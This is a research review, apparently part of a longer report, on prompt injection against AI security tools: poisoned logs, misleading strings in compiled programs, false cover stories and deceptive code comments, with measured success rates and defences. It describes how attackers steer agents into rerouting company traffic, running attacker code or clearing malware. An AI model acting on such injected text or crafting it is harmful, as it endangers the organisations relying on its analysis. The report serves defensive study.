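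Shah also ran the 32 attack texts through commercial prompt injection filters. Microsoft's filter caught one and Google's caught none, though both recognised the same texts when they appeared outside the log. He thinks the timestamps, service names and error codes made the injected text look like ordinary operations. Amazon's filter did not inspect tool output.

### Disclosed flaws in deployed assistants

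In December 2024, the security company Tenable reported the same weakness in Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for its cloud customers. According to Tenable's *The Trifecta*, the assistant read raw log entries, including the browser identifier of any request to a public service. Tenable sent a request with injected text in that field to a mock victim's service. When the victim asked the assistant to explain the log entry, the summary contained the attacker's phishing link. The injected text was hidden unless the user opened the additional details.

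Google confirmed the flaw in January 2025 and said in March that it had fixed it. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the fix stops the assistant from making links in log summaries clickable. This removes the easiest route to a phishing page, but it would not correct a summary that leaves out an attack. Tenable also said it should be possible for an attacker to make the assistant look up a customer's cloud resources and put the results in a link, but did not report having done it.

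Eye Security found that OpenClaw, an AI assistant that reads its own logs to solve problems, stored text from outside requests in those logs word for word, so anyone who could reach the software over the internet could write to them. In a sandbox test, however, OpenClaw detected the injected text and raised an alert. The maintainers patched the flaw before Eye Security published its findings. *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk* (Underhill, 2026) lists all versions before 2026.2.13 as affected.

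The most serious demonstration is Ghostjacking, which the security start-up Tenet presented at the DEF CON conference in August 2026. The attacker puts the injected text in the browser identifier of a malicious web request. Cloudflare's firewall blocks the request but logs it, including the identifier, and a coding agent reads the text when an analyst asks it to review the blocked requests. In Tenet's demonstration, the agent took the text for a real finding and tried to fix it by changing the records that direct the company's web and email traffic, which sent the traffic to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that this worked in nine out of ten attempts against Claude Code.

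SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the model in Claude Code was Sonnet 4.6, which never ran the injected command in Shah's 160 trials. Ten attempts are too few for a precise rate, and the two set-ups differed in many ways. One difference is that Shah used a fixed collection of texts, while Tenet targeted one product and, in at least one lab test, had an AI agent revise its text in response to the target's refusals. A model that resists every text in a fixed collection may still fail against this kind of adaptive attack. Pandey and Bhujang never revised a text after seeing an answer, so their study did not test adaptive attacks either.

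Tenet also attacked agents connected to Datadog and Sentry, two services that collect error reports from software. An outsider submitted fake reports using keys that website owners had left in public view. Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, repeated the attacker's proposed fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent then ran the attacker's code, because the fix came from Seer, which it treated as a trusted tool, and nothing showed that an outsider had written it.

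*“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026) reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. This figure seems to be based on how many of them use Cloudflare or Datadog, but a company is exposed only if it also connects an agent that can read the logs and act on them. Tenet's own search found at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare set-up, six of them in the Fortune 500, though this count covers only the organisations that Tenet could identify.

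Tenet reported its findings to the three companies in June. It later said that the companies had fixed what they could before the talk but acknowledged that they could not close the underlying weakness on their end. *Agentjacking* (Deeba, 2026) reports that Sentry responded to an earlier version of the attack by adding a filter that blocks the specific text Tenet had used in its test, which an attacker could presumably evade by using different text.

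## Injection through program files and reverse-engineering tools

The author of a program controls nearly everything an analysis agent reads in the program file, while a visitor to a website controls only a few fields of a log entry. Much of the file's content does nothing when the program runs, so an attacker can change the analysis without changing what the malware does.

### What a model sees of a compiled program

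A compiler translates a programmer's source code into instructions for the processor and drops the comments along the way. The result is usually too large for a model to read directly, so ordinary software first extracts a description. Marais, Quertier and Barrué (2025), in *Semantic Preprocessing for LLM-based Malware Analysis*, turn each Windows program into a report that covers:

- general details such as the file's name, size, hash and date of compilation
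- the sections, which are the named blocks that hold the program's code, data and icons
- the imported functions, which are the parts of Windows that the program calls on, for example to start another program
- signs of packing, a way of compressing or hiding code that both malware authors and ordinary software companies use
- behaviours that a set of rules recognises in the code

Many tools add the program's strings, and some add decompiled code.

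Malware authors can falsify some of these items more easily than others. The paper's example is WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, and its file lists a compilation date of 20 November 2010. Malware authors can set that date to anything and add any strings. Imported functions are harder to fake because the program needs the ones it uses, although malware can hide them by looking them up while it runs.

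The description is also much shorter than the program. The WannaCry file is about 3.5 megabytes, but the reports that Marais and colleagues gave their model averaged 403 tokens after being cut to the most relevant parts. A few sentences from an attacker could be a large share of a report that short.

An agent connected to a decompiler can request more output from it. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a malware-analysis agent that uses Ghidra, several decompilers and angr, a framework for reconstructing the paths a program can take. Such set-ups are no longer limited to specialist companies. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) reports that an open-source project linking coding agents such as Claude Code to Ghidra and IDA has more than 200,000 stars on GitHub.

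Models make mistakes with program files and the output of reverse-engineering tools even when nobody is trying to mislead them. SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* describes a system in which four agents, each with a different reverse-engineering tool, check one another's findings. In one early test, a tool changed a slash to an underscore in the address of the malware's server. In another, a decompiler error led an agent to report a "download" command that the malware did not have. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026), in *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, gave agents 24 puzzles from hacking competitions and found that the agents trusted misleading cues, including a function that never runs, and tried to explain away contrary evidence.

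### Misleading an agent connected to Ghidra

In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) of the US Naval Postgraduate School tested whether text inside a compiled program could make an agent describe a completely different program. They wrote four small, harmless programs and injected the text as strings, which a decompiler such as Ghidra keeps. The text did not affect what the programs did. An automated search had developed it against Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The researchers then had an agent analyse the compiled files through Ghidra, first with Qwen3-8B and then with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI.

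Both models misdescribed all four programs. One program prints a greeting, but the agent reported that it prints the first ten Fibonacci numbers. Another creates a certain file if it doesn't already exist, but the agent reported that it adds two numbers. The second mistake is closer to what a malware author would want, since analysts need to know when a program writes to the disk.

The larger model is the more interesting case because the researchers had not adapted the text to it. It also came across signs of what the programs really did. It listed the greeting among the strings that the first program prints, but ignored it in its conclusion. In one of the longer programs, it attributed the code that didn't fit its conclusion to reuse of older code. Nishizaka and colleagues saw similar behaviour in agents that held on to an early mistake and found reasons to dismiss whatever contradicted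 it.

The attack worked on all four programs, but the test was very small. The longest program had two functions, none was malware, and the researchers did not test a leading commercial model. They acknowledge that a human analyst would easily notice such a long and pointless string. The study shows that the attack can work on an agent whose report nobody checks, but not how often it would work on a real malicious program with thousands of functions.

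*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports a larger and better-controlled test. Santos-Grueiro made two versions of each of 20 harmless programs, one clean and one with injected text, and ran both to check that their recorded behaviour matched. The text was meant to make the model propose an unsafe action with one of its tools. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed the action in 35 of 40 cases with the altered programs and in none of the 40 with the clean ones. When the prompt presented the program's contents as data, separate from the analyst's instructions, the models still proposed it in 15 of 40 cases.

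In a later test, Santos-Grueiro took 16 new programs and gave the same two models actual output from Ghidra and two other tools. The injected text reached the models in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the unsafe action. The two tests differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell why the attack stopped working. But a high success rate in one set-up is a poor guide to the rate in another, even with the same models.

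Injected text can also be mistaken for evidence. In another part of the study, the altered programs contained text suggesting a capability they did not have. Three tools each extracted that text correctly, and the model's draft report cited their output to support the false claim that the программs had the capability. A checking rule that counted each tool's output separately accepted the claim in all 32 drafts that combined the three tools, but in none of the 48 drafts based on a single tool. The rule also accepted it in 6 of 32 drafts about clean programs, so injected text does not explain every error.

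Injected text is a problem for systems that rely on agreement between tools. In SentinelOne's system, a second tool could correct the garbled server address because only the first had misread it. But if an attacker has put a false statement in the file, every tool that works properly will find it. Their agreement confirms only that the statement is there. To detect that all the tools are repeating one source, a system needs a record of where each finding came from.

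### Choi and colleagues' test of false cover stories

The largest published effect on real malware comes from text that gives the model no instructions. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tried to get malicious programs judged benign by adding false claims that each was part of a legitimate security product and that its suspicious features were normal for such a product. They put this text in a small block of data that the program never executes and in some of the file's metadata.

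The researchers did not change the executable code or the imported functions, so the signs that would normally make an analyst suspicious remained. They argue that the malware therefore behaves as it did before. This is very plausible, but they did not run the altered files to confirm it.

The researchers took 50 malicious Windows programs from MalwareBazaar, a public collection of malware, and used their own software to turn each file into a report of its metadata, sections, imported functions and strings. A model read the report and gave a verdict of benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious, with a confidence score and a short explanation. Each model analyzed each file once. The researchers finalized the injected text before the main test, so the attack was not adaptive, although they had learned from small pilot tests which versions models tended to detect.

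Before the attack, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of the 50 programs as malicious. With the cover story added, it classified 30 of those 35 as benign. Plain commands to override the model's instructions, tested with the same channel, model and files, changed none of the 35 classifications to benign. Extra text alone or random variation is therefore unlikely to explain the 30 changes.

The result agrees with the experiments on logs, in which false claims of authority and false explanations of a fault worked far better than plain commands. A model that has learned to ignore commands in a file may still accept a plausible explanation, since its task requires weighing explanations. The quality of the explanation also matters. When Choi and colleagues compared three simpler explanations on Gemini, the share of files whose verdict changed to benign ranged from 40% to 83%.

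### Strict and soft success

Choi and colleagues use two versions of the attack success rate. Strict success counts only files that go from malicious to benign:

strict success = files malicious before and benign after ÷ files malicious before

For Gemini, this is 30 ÷ 35, or 85.7%. Soft success counts every file that loses its malicious verdict, whatever replaces it:

soft success = files malicious before and not malicious after ÷ files malicious before

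Gemini changed its verdict on one more file from malicious to suspicious, so its soft success rate is 31 ÷ 35, or 88.6%. The two rates are nearly the same because when the injection changed Gemini's verdict, the new verdict was almost always benign.

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never gave a benign verdict, so strict success was zero for both. But GPT gave a verdict other than malicious for 25 of the 35 files, and Claude did so for 15. The table also includes a second test on 40 malicious Linux programs.

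| Files and model | Benign after the attack | Suspicious or unknown | Strict success | Soft success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 85.7% | 88.6% |
| Windows, GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0% | 71.4% |
| Windows, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0% | 42.9% |
| Linux, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Linux, GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 0% | 2.5% |
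| Linux, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 0% | 7.5% |

### Why a downgrade to suspicious matters

A verdict of suspicious can still help the attacker, even though the model has not cleared the file. In a busy SOC, analysts often work through files in order of severity. If a team can examine 50 files a day and already has 50 labelled malicious, a file labelled suspicious waits until the next day, when new malicious files may push it back again. Meanwhile, the malware may be running on an employee's computer. A company that automatically blocks only files labelled malicious would also let the file through.

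How much the attacker gains from the downgrade depends on how long files wait in the queue. It would make little difference in a small team that examines every suspicious file within the hour. Soft success gives the attacker a chance to benefit, but Choi and colleagues did not measure delays in a real SOC, so their results don't show how often harm follows.

The cover story also lowered the models' reported confidence in some verdicts that did not change. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT's confidence fell by an average of 0.07 on ten files that it called malicious both before and after the attack. Claude's fell by 0.02 on 20 such files, which is probably too little for an analyst to notice. These scores are only self-reported, but a company that sorts alerts by confidence could still notice GPT's drop in its queue.

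### What the comparison between models can support

The figures for GPT and Claude are less certain than those for Gemini because all three use the same denominator, the 35 Windows files that Gemini called malicious before the attack. Any later verdict of benign or suspicious from Gemini is therefore a change. GPT and Claude may have already called some of these files suspicious before the attack, and the soft success rate would count those as successes too.

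This is a real possibility for GPT, because the confidence data include nine Windows files that it called suspicious both before and after the attack. Some of them may not be among the 35, but any that are would count towards the 71.4% even though the cover story did not change the verdict. The 71.4% and 42.9% are best read as the share of files that each model failed to call malicious under attack, and as upper limits on the share that the attack downgraded.

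The zeros for strict success do not have this problem, since GPT and Claude gave no benign verdicts on these files. But Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025 and is the oldest of the three models, so its poor result may reflect its age more than its maker. The researchers warn against treating the figures as a ranking.

Claude's explanations suggest one reason for its better result. When it kept the malicious verdict, it often treated the cover story as suspicious, noting that legitimate products rarely contain text excusing their behaviour to reverse engineers. It also compared the file's imported functions with those the claimed product would need. A failed cover story can therefore count against the file, much as Skynet's injected text did when a model reported it as an attempted prompt injection.

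The attack was weaker on Linux for all three models. Choi and colleagues think this is because the story fitted those files less well. Many of the Windows samples watch the screen or read other programs' memory, which a security product might have good reason to do. The Linux samples looked more like malware that takes over internet-connected devices, and a security product has less reason to behave like that.

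The explanation is sensible, but the test does not isolate it, because the file format, the type of malware and the wording of the story all changed together. The percentages are also not exactly comparable, because the Linux figures are out of all 40 files instead of only those that a model had recognised as malicious. Even so, the effect on GPT fell from 25 of 35 files to 1 of 40, which is too large a drop for the change in denominator alone to explain.

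Better models may resist such stories more often if they can check them against the code, and their ability to read compiled programs is improving quickly. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) introduced SRE-Bench, a benchmark of 262 program files. In August, the best of the five models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully solved 31.5%. By October, OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-6 Astra in a single attempt, according to *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026). OpenAI's set-up evidently differed from Zhang's, since OpenAI reported 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the newer model was far ahead in OpenAI's own comparison.

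SRE-Bench does not test injected text, and skill at reading code helps only if the tool supplies the code. The reports that Choi and colleagues gave their models contained no code, so a model could see that a program imported a function for reading another program's memory, but not how the program used that function. An agent connected to Ghidra could examine the code, though the experiments with such agents show that it may still rely on the attacker's description instead.

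### A prompt that warns the model

Choi and colleagues then tested the defence that takes the least work, a change to the model's instructions. In the new prompt, they told Gemini that an attacker controls the strings, section names and metadata in a file, and that it should verify any claims in the file about the file itself. The prompt did not mention cover stories, so it was not tailored to their own attack. They ran the old and new prompts at the same time on the same 35 files.

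Gemini called 29 files benign with the old prompt, one fewer than in the main test, and 15 with the new one, so strict success fell from 82.9% to 42.9%. Soft success fell from 31 files (88.6%) to 22 (62.9%). Gemini did no worse on any file with the new prompt, and the improvement is much too consistent to be chance.

The warning, a few sentences of instructions, roughly halved the number of benign verdicts. Gemini still judged 15 malicious programs benign after being told not to trust their contents. The researchers conclude that software outside the model should verify such claims, for example by checking a program's digital signature, but they did not test a system that does this.

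The test also could not measure whether the warning makes the model flag harmless programs. Every file was malicious, so a model that became suspicious of everything would have scored perfectly. Legitimate programs also contain product names, version numbers and descriptions of their functions, and a real security product has the same suspicious features that the cover story tried to excuse. A company would want to try the warning on many harmless programs before using it. The test also did not include a revised cover story, which an attacker who knew about the warning could write.

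### The effect on Windows Defender

The same alteration also affected Windows Defender, a conventional antivirus program. Defender detected 39 of the 50 programs before the researchers added the cover story, but missed 10 of those 39 afterwards. Choi and colleagues attribute the misses to the added data and changed metadata, which altered file features that Defender's signatures and other checks rely on.

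This was a side finding, and the researchers did not test whether meaningless data of the same size would have worked as well. It probably would have in some cases, since attackers have long altered files to avoid signatures. Defender still detected 29 of the altered programs, perhaps including many that Gemini called benign. The paper does not report how many files got past both.

That overlap matters to any company that uses one tool as a check on the other. Signatures and models work very differently, but here a single change to a file caused mistakes in both, for different reasons. The Linux test can't show whether their mistakes overlap, because Defender had not detected any of the 40 Linux files even before the attack.

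### Software that tries to blind AI analysis

Real malware has begun to combine a similar disguise with tools designed to obstruct language models. CBINEWS's *本用于对抗AI逆向工程的工具，正被拿来藏匿恶意代码* (2026), a Chinese trade press report, describes Blind LLM Agents, an open-source program that a software developer released in late October to stop AI from copying commercial software. Between 31 October and 17 November, SentinelLABS found 210 files on VirusTotal that matched its detection rule for the program. At least five antivirus engines had flagged 32 of them as malicious.

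Two of the files posed as part of SentinelOne's own security product. SentinelLABS thinks they are probably test versions of Kremlin, a Brazilian toolkit for stealing from bank accounts. A simple check would expose the disguise, since neither file had a digital signature and each was about 3 megabytes, compared with 47 for the real product. Kremlin's installer had already used a similar disguise, so its developers may have meant to fool people as much as models.

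SentinelLABS told an agent about the program's decoys and had it analyse one of the two files. The agent worked out the malware's main behaviour without running it. The researchers then tried two sample files that the developer had published, with and without the warning. The agent reached the main findings both ways, but without the warning it reached its limit of 4 million tokens or 80 responses before it finished the report.

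An unfinished report might be enough for an attacker, and the defender also wastes work on the analysis. But both disguised files had 19 malicious verdicts on VirusTotal, so the protection did not hide them from conventional engines. SentinelLABS's *The Latest Threat Research and Intelligence* adds that the program's traps can serve as detection signatures.

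## Misleading comments in source code

Companies use AI code reviewers to look for security flaws in new code and, in some cases, to find malicious scripts. These reviewers usually work on source code with its comments intact. Whoever wrote the code can add a false comment without changing what the code does.

Two studies from early 2026 measured how much misleading comments help an attacker. One found almost no effect, while the other found effects ranging from a large drop in detection to a large rise, depending on the model.

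### What a reviewer learns from comments

Comments can explain what code is for, which is often impossible to tell from the code alone. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi, 2026) gives the example of a line of Python that sorts words case-sensitively, which is a bug only if the programmer wanted case ignored. In the paper's experiment, models repaired faulty Java code up to three times as accurately when they had comments in both training and testing. The conditions were ideal, since another model had written the comments from the corrected code.

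Comments can also help a model find security flaws. In *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges*, Rahman and Sakib (2026) planted four flaws in a program that moves assets between blockchains and had five open-weight models review it. The models named the planted flaw in 574 of 2,400 reviews (24%) without comments and in 1,433 (60%) with the original comments restored.

Most of that gain came from comments that described the missing check. For the one flaw that no comment mentioned, correct answers fell from 30 to 20 out of 600. The models were largely taking the answer from the comments, which helps when a developer has left a note about a known problem, but not when an attacker wants to hide a flaw and leaves no such note.

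### Thornton's test of code reviewers

For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs (50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java), each with one known security flaw. Thornton prepared up to eight versions of each program that differed only in their comments. One had no comments, and others had accurate, neutral or subtly wrong ones. In the main adversarial version, the comments gave false assurances, for example that someone had already reviewed the code. Only 30 of the programs had the three versions with more elaborate deception.

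The table compares the programs without comments and with the false assurances. The last two columns count the flaws that each model found in only one of the two versions.

| Model | Found without comments | Found with false assurances | Flaws lost | Flaws gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
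| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

None of the differences is statistically significant (p > 0.21 for every model), but that alone does not rule out a small effect. By Thornton's calculation, even if the assurances had hidden five flaws from a model and revealed none, the p-value would have been 0.063, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. The last two columns are more convincing evidence against an effect. Across all eight models, 48 detections were lost and 53 gained when the assurances were present, which is about what random variation between runs would produce.

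The elaborate comments were no more effective. They were tested on 30 programs that were easier than the other 70, which made detection appear to rise. The 30 programs included no Java, and the commercial models found 98.0% of the flaws in them without any comments, compared with 90.5% for the other 70.

The scoring could hide some successful attacks. An answer counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for the flaw, so a model could score by repeating the flaw's name from a comment while calling the code safe. Thornton checked 74 answers and found one clear case of this, among 14 answers about the elaborate comments. The problem is probably small, but 14 answers are too few to be sure. The programs were also only 15 to 60 lines long, much shorter than most real files.

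### Cloudflare's test on malicious scripts

Cloudflare's study began after its threat researchers noticed a surge, in March 2026, in scripts that used Workers, the company's service for running customers' code, to relay VPN and proxy traffic. One script contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI reviewers, in several languages, stating that the file was harmless.

The researchers then took 100 scripts that Cloudflare had confirmed as malicious or abusive, of which 52% were phishing scripts and 35% were proxies. They inserted similar notices at random points in the code, from one per script to 1,000. They tested 23 variants of each script on seven unnamed models, three of them flagship models and four faster and cheaper. Cloudflare reports 18,400 calls in total, although 23 variants of 100 scripts on seven models would come to 16,100.

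The effect differed between models. Twenty comments cut one cheap model's detection rate from 90% to 67% but raised another's from 65% to 75%. The flagship models' rates stayed the same or rose by up to five points. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models flagged more scripts than they had originally, and one model's rate rose from 65% to 91%. Cloudflare thinks the repetition itself led these models to flag more scripts.

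Averaged over the seven models, detection was 68% with no added comments, 67% with 20 and 75% with 1,000. The average agrees well with Thornton's result, but it doesn't reflect the risk to a company using the model whose detection rate fell by 23 points.

However, that model's original 90% is hard to interpret because the test included no harmless scripts and some models flag nearly everything. In Rahman and Sakib's test without comments, five of the six model configurations flagged the secure version of the program in at least 93% of runs.

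Cloudflare puts more weight on the share of a file that the comments take up. It concludes that comments help the attacker most when they are a tiny part of the file, and give the attacker away when they are a large part. The models flagged 67.3% of the scripts with no added comments. Detection fell to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, then rose to 77.0% at 1% to 10%, 97.9% at 25% to 50%, and 98.9% above 50%.

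File size could explain much of this pattern. The next table gives detection rates by size.

| File size | Scripts | No added comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

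A few comments take up a smaller share of a large file than of a small one, and the models missed most of the largest files even without comments. Comments can fill a quarter of a file only if the rest is fairly small, and the models caught nearly all the small files anyway. Within each size group, adding 20 comments raised or lowered detection by at most about seven percentage points. Weighted by the number of scripts, the overall detection rate is about 67% both with no added comments and with 20.

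File size itself has a much larger effect. Many of the big files are mostly ordinary library code with a few malicious lines. Cloudflare gives two reasons why models miss these lines: the file may not fit in the context window, or the harmless code may draw the model's attention away from them. The largest window in the test held 2.8 MB, so no model received a complete file from the group over 3 MB. The 17.6% therefore does not measure how often a model would miss malicious lines that it had received.

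When code contained 1,000 or more comments, some flagship models returned garbled text or refusals instead of a verdict. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers from its figures for comment share.

### Why other studies find larger effects

Both studies mostly used prewritten, general assurances that the code was safe. A false claim about one specific operation can be more persuasive, like the false cover stories in compiled files. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models real C and C++ functions with notes from a code-analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that a necessary safety check was present, and others falsely stated that one was missing.

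The false reassurances lowered detection by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations, while the false alarms never lowered accuracy significantly. DeepSeek Chat disputed the false alarms in 80% of its answers but the false reassurances in only 28%. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false reassurances, so it was able to check both. Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm prompts a model to look for the missing check, while a reassurance can lead it to stop looking.

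Thornton had also tested DeepSeek Chat, and its detection rate rose by four percentage points with false assurances in the comments. In Liu and Gao's study, the rate fell by eight points, from 61% to 53% of 290 functions. The provider may have updated the model between the tests, and a tool's output is more credible than the code author's comments. Liu and Gao's functions were also harder, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. Thornton's open-weight models found only 53% to 72% of the flaws without comments, and misleading comments did not lower their detection rate on average.

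An attacker who can revise the text after seeing the reviewer's answer has a further advantage. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed and adaptive text on the same two commercial review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit. The proposed changes would bring back 33 known flaws in real software projects, and the misleading text appeared in the description of each change as well as in comments. In 264 tests, fixed templates improved the attacker's result only once, and five repeats of that test all failed to reproduce the approval. Some templates made the reviewer more suspicious.

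Text tailored to the change, and revised after any rejection, won approval in 32 of the 33 cases. Fifteen of those approvals came before any revision, so the tailoring accounts for part of the difference. The attacker can test revisions on a private copy of the tool, so the defender sees only the version that finally passed. In a different paper also titled *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), adaptive comments changed more than 90% of the correct verdicts of each of four research detectors, all built on small or older models.

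Thornton's and Cloudflare's fixed comments are therefore a reasonable test of text that someone copies from file to file, as malware authors did with FRUITSHELL's comment. They provide little evidence about an attacker who has time to practise against the same reviewer.

The studies also count success differently. Thornton compares detection over all the programs, so a newly found flaw cancels out a lost one. The usual attack success rate covers only the items first judged correctly, so it ignores newly found flaws. By that measure, Thornton's results become 1% to 7% for the commercial models and 14% to 23% for the open-weight ones. Most of the open-weight losses are probably random variation, because those three models missed 34 flaws they had found before but also found 40 they had missed. The rate alone would suggest a moderately successful attack. A study that reports such a rate should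 also run the same review twice without an attack and count how many verdicts change.

Neither random variation nor the choice of measure can explain the results of Alexopoulos and colleagues. Four of their 33 changes won approval without persuasive text, three of them because of a bug in CodeRabbit, but 28 of the other 29 won approval with it. Resubmitting rejected changes with the same text was much less effective than revising the text.

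Thornton and Cloudflare tested only code that a good reviewer should flag. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also tested sound code, and changed only the context, such as the supposed author or the result of an earlier scan. These changes affected the judgments of all eight models, mainly by making them more or less likely to flag any code, flawed or sound. The models did not get better at telling the two apart. The comments that raised detection in Cloudflare's test may therefore have raised false alarms too.

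### What removing comments costs

Cloudflare advises companies to remove comments before analysis and calls this trivial but highly effective, though its report describes no test of it. Thornton tested removal on four commercial models and advises against it. DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93.0% with false assurances in the comments to 89.0% with comments removed, and Sonar Pro's fell from 92.0% to 91.0%. Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 94.0% to 96.9%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 91.9% to 95.9%.

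There is little evidence for Thornton's conclusion that removing comments hurts weaker models because they depend on helpful context in the comments. DeepSeek Chat had the same 89.0% rate on uncommented code in the main test, where the difference from 93.0% was not statistically significant. Sonar Pro had the highest rate of all eight models on uncommented code, so it is not a weak model by that measure. The comments in this test were written to deceive, so a loss of helpful context is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

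Rahman and Sakib's experiment is better evidence that removing comments can harm a review, because it used the program's original comments. The amount of harm depends on whose code the company is reviewing. Removing comments from its own developers' code may discard notes about known problems. Comments in an unknown script are less helpful for judging the code, but removing them may discard a lead on who wrote it, like the Spanish comments in the Colombian campaign.

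Defenders also have to remove misleading text from every place where an attacker can write it. When Alexopoulos and colleagues deleted only the description of each change, the tools still approved 13 of the 32 changes they had approved before. Deleting the comments and commit messages as well restored detection in every case where the misleading text had caused the tools to miss the problem.

A company can also run the review twice, once with comments and once without, and keep everything either run finds. In Thornton's test, this found 96.1% of the flaws, compared with 93.2% for removing comments alone. It doubles the cost of each review. It probably also produces more false alarms, because it keeps those from both runs, though Thornton did not measure this.

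## What signatures miss and what language models get wrong

Language models make mistakes even when no attacker is trying to mislead them. The models in Cloudflare's test missed most of the largest malicious scripts before anyone had added a comment to them, and Thornton's open-weight models missed many flaws in code that had no comments. Signatures fail for different reasons, and a company that uses both methods needs to know the ordinary mistakes of each.

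### How a signature produces a result

In a hash check, the scanner looks up the file's hash in a list. A match almost certainly means the file is an exact copy of one that somebody has already examined. According to the manual for ClamAV, a free antivirus program, hash checks are only for static malware, whose bytes are the same in every copy. MacDonald, who develops the web server scanner Linux Malware Detect, argues in *AI-Generated Webshells* that hashes worked for so long because most attackers used the same few published tools.

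A pattern rule can still match after some bytes change, because its author can leave those bytes unspecified. The YARA documentation also describes conditions on where a pattern appears and how often, such as exactly six times.

MacDonald's example is a rule for webshells, which are scripts that let an attacker control a web server. The rule requires a file to contain code that reads a visitor's request, code that decodes data, and code that runs the result. It matches both a webshell written as one dense line and a long, commented version of the kind a language model writes, because both call the same functions even though their hashes differ. MacDonald offers this as an argument and gives no detection rate.

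Some scanners add up several clues instead of relying on one. Nextron Systems' *Other Topics*, a chapter of the manual for the scanner THOR, explains how this works. Each match has a score for severity and confidence. THOR sorts the scores from highest to lowest (s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on) and calculates:

total = 100 × [1 − (1 − s₀/100) × (1 − s₁/200) × (1 − s₂/400) × …]

The formula gives the highest score full weight, the next one half and the one after that a quarter. If a file has five matches with scores of 70, 70, 50, 40 and 40, the scores add up to 270, but the formula gives 84. A total of 40 produces a notice and 60 a warning. A total above 80 produces an alert, but for files only if at least one match scores more than 75, so this file gets a warning.

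Nextron added that last condition because weak clues had been adding up to false alerts. One harmless program, for example, had a misleading .txt extension and was in a temporary folder. Employees often rename programs that way to get them through mail filters. Rule authors can also give negative scores to things that tend to cause false alarms. In the manual's example, a network scanner's file name scores 70 but its usual folder scores −30, so the result is a notice.

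### What signatures do well

All of this is comparison and arithmetic, so it is fast and takes very little computation per file. In a master's thesis, Zane tested an AI agent on 60 real alerts from a working security system. A fixed filter for known false alarms settled 15% of the alerts in an average of 0.1 seconds without using a model, while the average investigation took 233 seconds. The two times are not directly comparable because the filter handled only the easy cases, but a model would have needed far longer than 0.1 seconds even for those.

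A signature rule gives the same result every time it runs on the same file. An analyst who doubts a match can look up which pattern caused it and correct the rule if it was wrong. Signatures also don't interpret instructions or claims in the file.

### Where signatures fail

Someone must see a piece of malware, or something similar, before they can write a signature for it. The conventional engines on VirusTotal missed Gaslight for a month, and the first file of the Colombian campaign until VirusTotal's model described it.

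Small changes can also prevent signatures from detecting an attack. Changing one byte stops a hash from matching, and a pattern rule fails once the attacker changes the content it checks. Windows Defender similarly lost detections after Choi and colleagues added their cover story.

A rule's author can respond by broadening the rule, but then it may match legitimate software. MacDonald admits that the three-part webshell rule would also match a legitimate plugin that accepts input, decompresses it and runs a command. The rules that ship with the scanner therefore add conditions, such as the size of the file. The largest companies' products also raise false alarms. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* describes how Microsoft's product flagged ordinary Google Search links, though a signature may not have caused that mistake.

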